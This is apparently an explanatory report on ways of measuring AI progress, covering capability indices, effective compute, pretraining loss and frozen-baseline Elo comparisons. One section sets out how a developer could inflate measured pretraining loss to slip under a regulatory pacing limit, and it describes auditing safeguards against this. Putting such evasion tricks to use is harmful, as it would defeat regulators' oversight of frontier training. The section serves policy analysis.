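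One number captures most of what the benchmarks have in common, but the mix of benchmarks determines what counts as general. If most of the new hard tests are coding tests, a model that is unusually good at coding will rise on the general scale even if its other abilities don't improve. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight, because Epoch AI fits average scores for whole benchmarks, not answers to individual questions. FrontierMath enters as two benchmarks, one for the hardest tier and one for the rest, so it counts for more than it would as a single test.

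A general index can miss a large gain in the ability that matters. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an internal Anthropic model was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's version of the index, or about a month of progress, but it made a big jump on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. One explanation, which thezvi offers as a guess, is that Anthropic deliberately did not give the model a broad range of general skills. An alarm for automated AI research that relied on the general index could have missed the jump.

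Epoch AI also publishes separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. A model with a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into the hacking scale, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

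A four-axis version of the index, fitted in August 2026, scores each model on four abilities and includes nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. A single scale did not fit both models and people well, because most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and little better than guessing on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse.

| Axis | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 |
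|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2 and other abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA and other old tests | Unknown, as no frontier model had taken the defining tests |

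This version can be used to answer questions that the general index can't, but its estimates are much less secure. The table of scores was only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker, and at first the program produced different results each time it ran. The results stabilized only after its designers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human tiers differently, mainly on the agentic axis. The assumption about new releases also makes this version poorly suited to detecting whether progress has stopped, because it biases the estimates toward improvement where the scores are inconclusive.

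### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. The company wanted to see whether its models were improving faster than before. The AECI uses the same formula as the ECI, with scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Private benchmarks help because other developers can't train on them and because there are many more of them than public ones.

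The AECI and the public index use different units, although both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives AECI values of 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149 for OpenAI's o3, a gap of nine points. In Epoch AI's September figures, the same two models have 141.8 and 147.1, a gap of about five. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes an AECI trend of about 13.6 points a year for Anthropic's frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 14 points a year on the public scale. This similarity doesn't make the points interchangeable, because the two trends cover different models and different tests.

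The mismatch arises mainly because few models have been run on both Anthropic's internal tests and the public ones. This is the weak link from the three-model example, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two indices because of it. The indices also handle model settings differently. Anthropic treats each setting of a model as a separate model and reports the one with the highest overall value. Epoch AI can take a model's mathematics score from one setting and its coding score from another, so its value may reflect a combination of scores that no single setting achieves.

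Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, and its margins of error partly account for it. It fitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported how far the results spread. Epoch AI's intervals treat the list of benchmarks as fixed, so they leave out this uncertainty. Refitting with random subsets would be a useful addition to the public index.

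Outsiders can't check an AECI value, because they can't see most of the tests. Anthropic says anyone can reproduce the method with public scores. Anthropic could therefore publish a second value for each new model, using only public benchmarks and Epoch AI's anchors, and readers could compare it with the values for other companies' models.

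## Compute-equivalent gains and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike a point on Epoch AI's index, it has a meaning outside the index, and models trained with more of it are generally more capable. We can therefore express any other improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a search engine, even when researchers had tested the techniques on different benchmarks. Their calculation has four steps:

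1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a model would need to match the second result without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step relies on a scaling curve, which shows how performance rises with training compute for one family of models. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to a test score, and that a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40%. A new technique raises its score to 47%. Without the technique, those seven points would take 10^0.7 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 5. The gain also depends on the slope of the curve, so if each tenfold increase added only five points, the same improvement would be a gain of 10^1.4, or about 25.

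Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, so most of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a calendar and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and adding them usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute. These examples, all from before 2024, show the range:

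| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | Unchanged |

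### Multiplying hardware by efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer uses twice as much training compute as before, and its new methods are three times as efficient, so they reach the same performance with a third of the compute. Its effective compute is now 2 × 3 = 6 times as large. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on six times the original compute.

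Hardware compute is easier to estimate than algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. Together, these figures imply that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. An alarm set at a 1,000-fold increase would go off after three years at the lower rate and about two years at the higher one.

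### The falling cost of a fixed target

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute it takes to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model that identifies objects in photographs. By 2019, a newer design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute to reach that accuracy, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much compute per pass. On average, the compute needed had halved every 16 months.

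A target like this does not saturate, because a better method can still reach it with less compute. But it measures the compute needed for an old ability, not what the newest models can do, so it supplies only one of the two factors in effective compute. For the other factor, Hernandez and Brown used the growth in compute for the largest training runs, which was 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency had risen 25-fold by then, so effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

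Even the figure of 44 depends on details of training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and if its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Gains also vary by task. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed quality fell 61-fold in only three years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated efficiency gains from how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from fixed collections. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a margin of error from five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a margin from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Together with a millionfold increase in hardware compute, this gain would have increased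 effective compute 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that their data contained no direct example of an efficiency gain even half as large as 22,000-fold.

Their method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this could distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. In controlled experiments, errors fell with dataset size with an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. Whitfill tentatively suggests that the rate of progress could be overstated ninefold, which would turn a 2.8-fold yearly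 gain into one of about 12%. But the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the method would understate progress if the developers with the most data had the best algorithms.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI measured performance on its own capability scale. It related a model's capability C to its training compute F by the formula

C = k ln F + b

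where k is the slope and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. It estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

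The three generations gave slopes from 0.12 to 0.20, and estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 1 to 50 times. Any conversion of a capability scale into compute has this uncertainty, and the slope matters even more over larger gaps in capability. For example, GPT-5 was 1.05 points above GPT-4 on the paper's scale. That gap is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 500 at the average slope, by 190 at a slope of 0.20, and by 6,300 at a slope of 0.12.

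Estimating efficiency progress by comparing individual models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a typical month's progress, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that the 60× figure came mainly from two starting models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. The reader expected that excluding these two models would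 give a figure close to earlier estimates.

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, later estimated a gain of only 1.6-fold a year, but held training data and model size fixed.

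| What stays fixed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on photographs, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Capability on the Rosetta Stone scale | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Score on the Artificial Analysis index | 60 times |
| Capability, counting all stages of training (Ho's 2026 guess) | 10 times (range 2 to 50) |
| Training data and model size | 1.6 times |

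Some of this spread comes from data. "Algorithmic efficiency" in most of these estimates covers every improvement other than compute, including better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared public training recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

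### Gains that grow with scale

Multiplying hardware by efficiency assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models with the LSTM, a leading design before 2017, and with the Transformer, which has since replaced it in nearly all language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

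Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute of large models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from the innovations they counted. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the total is far less certain than the small-scale results.

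Their experiments also show that compute-equivalent gains don't simply multiply. The separate gains from the improvements they tested multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements had a gain of only 7.9 over the LSTM.

If gains grow with scale, the apparent rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models with increasing compute and the same design, a Transformer that activates only part of its network for each piece of text. This design has a constant gain of 2 over an ordinary Transformer, so its efficiency grows by 0% a year by that comparison. But compared with an LSTM, the efficiency of the same series grows by 63% a year, even though the design hasn't changed.

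Suppose hardware compute for this series grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. Effective compute then grows 4.1-fold a year with the ordinary Transformer as the reference, but 6.7-fold with the LSTM. After five years, it has grown about 1,200-fold with the Transformer as the reference and 13,000-fold with the LSTM. A company rule that applies once effective compute has grown by a set multiple therefore needs to specify its reference.

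An alarm for faster change is less sensitive to this choice of reference. If performance follows a power law in compute for both references, switching between them multiplies the logarithm of every increase by the same number, here about 1.35, so a doubling of the logarithmic growth rate appears as a doubling on either reference.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also rejects simply multiplying compute by efficiency. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit them. Evidence from released models is weaker than the experimental evidence. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra compute raised MMLU-Pro scores more in later periods than earlier ones. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant, so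 the effect may be real but too small to detect in that data.

### Where a single curve breaks down

The gain differs between tasks, as InstructGPT's results showed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score a model could reach after further training, given the amount of compute used in its main training. This limit was fairly stable over time on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics. Part of the stability may come from the short intervals they compared, mostly three months each, since a threefold yearly gain in efficiency amounts to only about 1.3-fold in three months.

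The old method can't produce some abilities with any amount of compute. A model without a calendar can't work out today's date, however long it trains, so neither C′ nor the compute-equivalent gain exists. METR (2026) makes the same point about spending, that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. Hernandez and Brown noted that even where an old method could succeed in principle, the answer might be an astronomical number with little meaning, and they recommended showing the whole scaling curve in such cases. They also thought that fixed-target estimates probably understate progress, because the count starts only after some system has reached the target, which leaves out the breakthrough that made reaching it possible.

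Newer training methods cause a different problem. Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that succeeds on practice tasks, and they work longer on each answer. Their performance therefore depends on the compute used for the main training, for reinforcement learning and for answering, and no single curve can show all three. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as older models would have with about ten times the training compute, although the reasoning models also cost more to run.

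The gain from a reasoning model, like the cyber-range scores, depends on the token budget. The AI Security Institute found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Running a model at a given level of performance also gets cheaper, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

Companies rarely publish how much compute went into a model, especially for reinforcement learning. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the figure misleading even when it is public. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute that went into BERT, which is why the gain appears to be more than 30-fold.

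### What a fixed public recipe would cure

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that efficiency trends are meaningful only with a fixed, named reference algorithm. A public body could provide one by choosing a published model design, a fixed collection of text and fixed training settings. It would use this recipe to train models at several sizes, test them, and publish the curve of score against training compute. A new model's effective compute would then be the compute the recipe needs to reach the same score.

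This would remove the dependence on the reference, because everyone would use the same one. Testers would measure the slope instead of inferring it from a few families of Llama models. They also wouldn't need to know a company's training compute, because they could read effective compute from the model's score. Distillation and gains that grow with scale would no longer distort the total, though testers would still need the company's figures to divide it between hardware and algorithms.

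The differences between tasks would remain, so the public body would have to publish a separate figure for each test. It could fix the budget for answering, but a recipe without reinforcement learning might gain little from a large budget. Abilities that the recipe can't produce would still have no compute-equivalent value.

The public body would also have to extrapolate, because it could not afford to train its reference models at frontier scale. Suppose its largest run used 10^23 operations, and a new model's score corresponded to 10^28 on the extended curve. A 10% error in the slope over those five orders of magnitude would change the compute estimate about threefold. On a hard test, the small reference models might all score zero, leaving no curve to extend. So the recipe would work best with a measure on which even small models improve steadily, such as their error in predicting text.

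## Pretraining loss on a fixed text

Pretraining is usually a language model's first and longest training stage. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code, and its average error at this task is its pretraining loss. Developers have long tracked this number internally. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs, and their chief scientists disagreed over how much it can measure.

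### Two lines of arithmetic

Before each token, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a very short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Then

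loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15

perplexity = e^1.15 = 3.2

The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

Loss on a fixed text can still measure progress after a benchmark like MMLU has saturated. An exam question gives no more information once every model answers it correctly, but a model that already gives the right token a probability of 80% can still lower its loss by raising that probability to 85%.

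The loss can't fall to zero on real text, though, because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. For example, a programmer may choose arbitrarily between "total" and "sum" as a variable name. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, and nobody knows its value. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.73. That drop is half of the possible improvement if the floor is 0.70, but only about 7% of it if the floor is 0.30.

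### Tokens and bytes

Different models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 bytes equally well, each with a total loss of 200. (An ordinary English letter takes up one byte of storage.) The first model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token, and the second model's cuts it into 200, for a loss of 1.00 per token. The second model looks worse only because its tokens are longer.

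This affects comparisons between real models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this problem, and both models in the example get 0.20. But the result still depends on which text the tester chose and what each model was trained on. A model that trained on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han used benchmark questions instead of loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different text collections.

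The choice of text may matter less among large models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured tokenizer-independent loss for the base models (the versions after pretraining) behind 19 open-weight reasoning models. The paper used three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous), all newer than the models' training data. Results on the three mixes correlated strongly, but results on single datasets did not always agree as well, so a common test text should probably draw on several sources.

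### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

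| Loss | Models | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Under 0.8 | Recent models | Large advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A newer model | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |

Pachocki expects more abilities of this importance to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones, and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

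Most of the fall in loss is recent. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. The loss began to drop with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times. The November model's successors would take about two and a half months to enter Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range at the faster rate, and almost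 a year and a half at the slower one.

The sudden change may have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once the company solved the problem, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects delayed progress that would otherwise have been spread over the flat part, and the rate may not last.

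Another concern, which Mowshowitz reports, is that the chart doesn't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which roughly doubled the number of different tokens. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens and a higher loss on each. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old one, and there would be a real improvement during the flat stretch. The tokenizer change can't explain the fall in 2026, because it happened two years earlier.

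OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. All 13 models predicted the same text, so the effect of an unusually hard or easy passage partly cancels out when we compare them, but a small set can still be unrepresentative. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artifact, and that recent models may do well because they trained on more code. Mowshowitz doubts the first suggestion, and Ivanov's results on different kinds of text are some evidence against the second. OpenAI could settle both by publishing the same 13 models' loss per byte on several other texts.

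Pachocki names four limitations of the measure. Each company uses its own test data, so the published values are not comparable. A loss figure doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, and near it a tiny improvement could correspond to a large advance in ability.

### Why loss is worth tracking

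The evidence for loss as a measure of progress is strongest when the training data, tokenizer and type of model stay the same. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whether they had reached it through a larger network or more training. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. A tester who followed only the task scores would have seen no improvement before that point, even though the loss was already falling.

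A developer can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and before anyone has written a test for the new model's abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an "excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pretraining loss also has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as larger training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that a model's loss now indicates its capability much better than its training compute does.

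### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's reply appeared on 4 December 2026. It included Anthropic's own loss curve, and compared both companies' losses with scores on the AECI, its private version of Epoch AI's index. The figures here are those that 机器之心 gives from the post:

| Model | Loss, on its company's own text | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
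| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Kaplan attributes gains like this to large-scale reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't change the base model's loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so loss ranks these two models in the wrong order. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

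Anthropic chose these examples from a period when reinforcement learning was new and pretraining at OpenAI had stalled, so they probably show the blind spot at its largest. In Ivanov's broader analysis, the public ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss among the 19 open-weight models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. On these figures, about half of the progress (52%, with a margin from 35% to 75%) would not have shown up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' models, and a developer that could not improve its pretraining might put more effort into the later stages of training.

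Capability indices can also miss changes that show up in pretraining loss. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index (MCI) showed a matching break. Three METR researchers suggest a possible reason in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and both indices use tests that allow many tokens. If OpenAI's earlier models were improving mainly at using extra tokens and its later ones mainly at prediction, the indices could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

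Anthropic's curve bends less sharply than OpenAI's. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 0.237, and Anthropic's strongest internal model reached 0.225 in November. From April to November, the loss fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because it uses a date before release for the internal model but the announcement date for Mythos Preview. METR thinks Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, but that the change was less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never gone flat.

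*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights. The ratio between Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 therefore has no useful meaning.

### The model that never writes a Z

Companies normally want good test results, but a company that faced a limit on how low its models' loss could go would have a reason to make that loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A developer could surely build a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single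 Z in the test text would make the model's average loss infinite.

An infinite loss would be obvious, but a smaller increase from the same cause could look plausible. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test text contain a certain letter, and a model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens then adds 13.8 to the total loss instead of less than one, which raises the average by about 0.13. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's, even though the model would still do almost everything that customers care about as well as before.

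An auditor could catch this trick by looking at the loss token by token. Kaplan lists methods that are harder to tell from ordinary engineering. A developer might change how it lowers the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, add a second training goal besides predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format unlike the training data. Any of these can raise the loss without weakening the finished model. They do the developer little commercial harm, because nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss. Making a model look weaker on the ECI, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or reporting false results.

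Larsen and colleagues propose two safeguards. An independent body would keep a shared dataset for all frontier companies, which they think would be fairly easy to make. Technical auditors would read the companies' pretraining code and data, and might give a model some extra training to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They concede that what counts as gaming may be unclear. For example, a company could have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen its loss on single tokens.

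Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its result on a particular dataset. That view is reasonable when companies publish the figure only for information, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, but under a binding limit, an auditor would have to rule out such sabotage.

### Loss against the six tests

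Loss does best on the first test, having a fixed reference. The text file doesn't change, and measuring loss per byte keeps the unit the same when tokenizers change. The text must stay out of training data. OpenAI's rivals can't easily train on its internal code, but OpenAI can, so a shared dataset would need fresh text from time to time. Testers could link results on the old and new texts by running a few stored base models on both, which takes each model one pass through each file.

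There is room above the best system, as the second test requires, though the unknown floor means that nobody can say how much.

Loss fails the third test, equal steps. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. The figures from 2026 support this. If OpenAI's loss fell several times faster while two capability indices kept to their trends, a drop of 0.01 can't correspond to a fixed number of points on either index.

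The fourth test is whether the unit suits old and new systems alike. Unlike almost every other measure, loss on a text requires no prompts, tools or token budget. However, the tester needs the base model and its exact probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A model that does not generate text token by token may not have a comparable loss.

Pretraining loss is fairly well protected against gaming, the fifth test, when it is used as a published record, but poorly protected when it sets a limit and no auditors check it.

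Loss is weakest on the sixth test, public understanding. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, perplexity on OpenAI's code fell from 2.47 to 2.14. A reader could not tell from those two numbers that the later model belongs to a generation that solves open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

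## Frozen older models as baselines

A frozen baseline is an older model that testers keep unchanged so they can compare new models with it. Both models do the same tasks, and a judge decides whose work is better. Because the old model can attempt new tasks too, testers can write new ones every year instead of keeping the tasks the same, as a fixed task suite requires. This makes leaked questions much less of a problem. Most people would also find it easier to grasp that a new model beats an old one 91 times out of 100 than that its perplexity has fallen.

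### Leads of 400, 800 and 1,200 points

Testers usually express the result in Elo points. If the new model's rating is d points above the old one's, its expected win rate, counting a tie as half a win, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the logistic curve from the first section, with the old model's rating in place of the test's difficulty, so it flattens in the same way.

| Lead | Expected win rate | Losses in 1,000 comparisons |
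|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 400 | 91% | 91 |
| 800 | 99% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1 |

A frozen opponent saturates too. A model with a true lead of 1,200 points has a 37% chance of winning all 1,000 comparisons against it, and the best-fitting estimate of the lead is then infinite.

The remedy is a chain of intermediate models, each close enough to the next to win sometimes. The tester measures the gap between each adjacent pair and adds up the gaps. If a pair is compared n times and one model's win rate is p, the standard error of their gap is about 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) points. Suppose the true lead is 1,200 points, the gaps are equal, and the tester can run 1,200 comparisons in all.

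| Links | Comparisons per link | Win rate in each link | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 99.9% | About 160 points, if the old model wins at all |
| 3 | 400 | 91% | 52 points |
| 6 | 200 | 76% | 70 points |

Three links are better than one because the weaker model in each comparison wins often enough to show how far behind it is. Six are worse than three because errors add up across links, and so does bias. If the judge's taste adds ten points to the newer model's score in every link, the total is 30 points too high with three links and 60 with six.

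Adding up the gaps also assumes that if model A beats model B, and B beats model C, then A will beat C. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this common assumption fails when AI models are the judges. A tester can check for this by also directly comparing models two links apart.

### Why the tasks still matter

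New tasks can change the measured lead even when both models stay the same. Suppose a new model wins 91% of comparisons on hard requests, a lead of 400 points. The tester then adds an equal number of requests so easy that both answers are perfect and the judge picks at random. The win rate drops to about 70%, and the lead shrinks to 151 points. A tester who replaces the tasks therefore has to keep their mix of difficulty roughly constant, or run several old models on both the old and new tasks and correct for the difference.

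Computer chess has the longest record of this kind of measurement. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published a rating list since 1984. Each entry is a program on a named computer, so running the program on a faster machine creates a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged. The association originally set the level of the list from games against Swedish tournament players. In 2000 it lowered every rating by 100 points because the list had come to look too high compared with human ratings. This kept the gaps between programs the same, whereas the gaps between models changed when Artificial Analysis revised its index.

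Even in chess, where every program plays the same game, testers had to change the tasks. The strongest programs now draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, which pulls their scores towards 50% and hides differences in strength. Testers therefore start games from openings that favour one side and let each program play both sides. The Elo gap between two programs then depends on which openings the testers choose.

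### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

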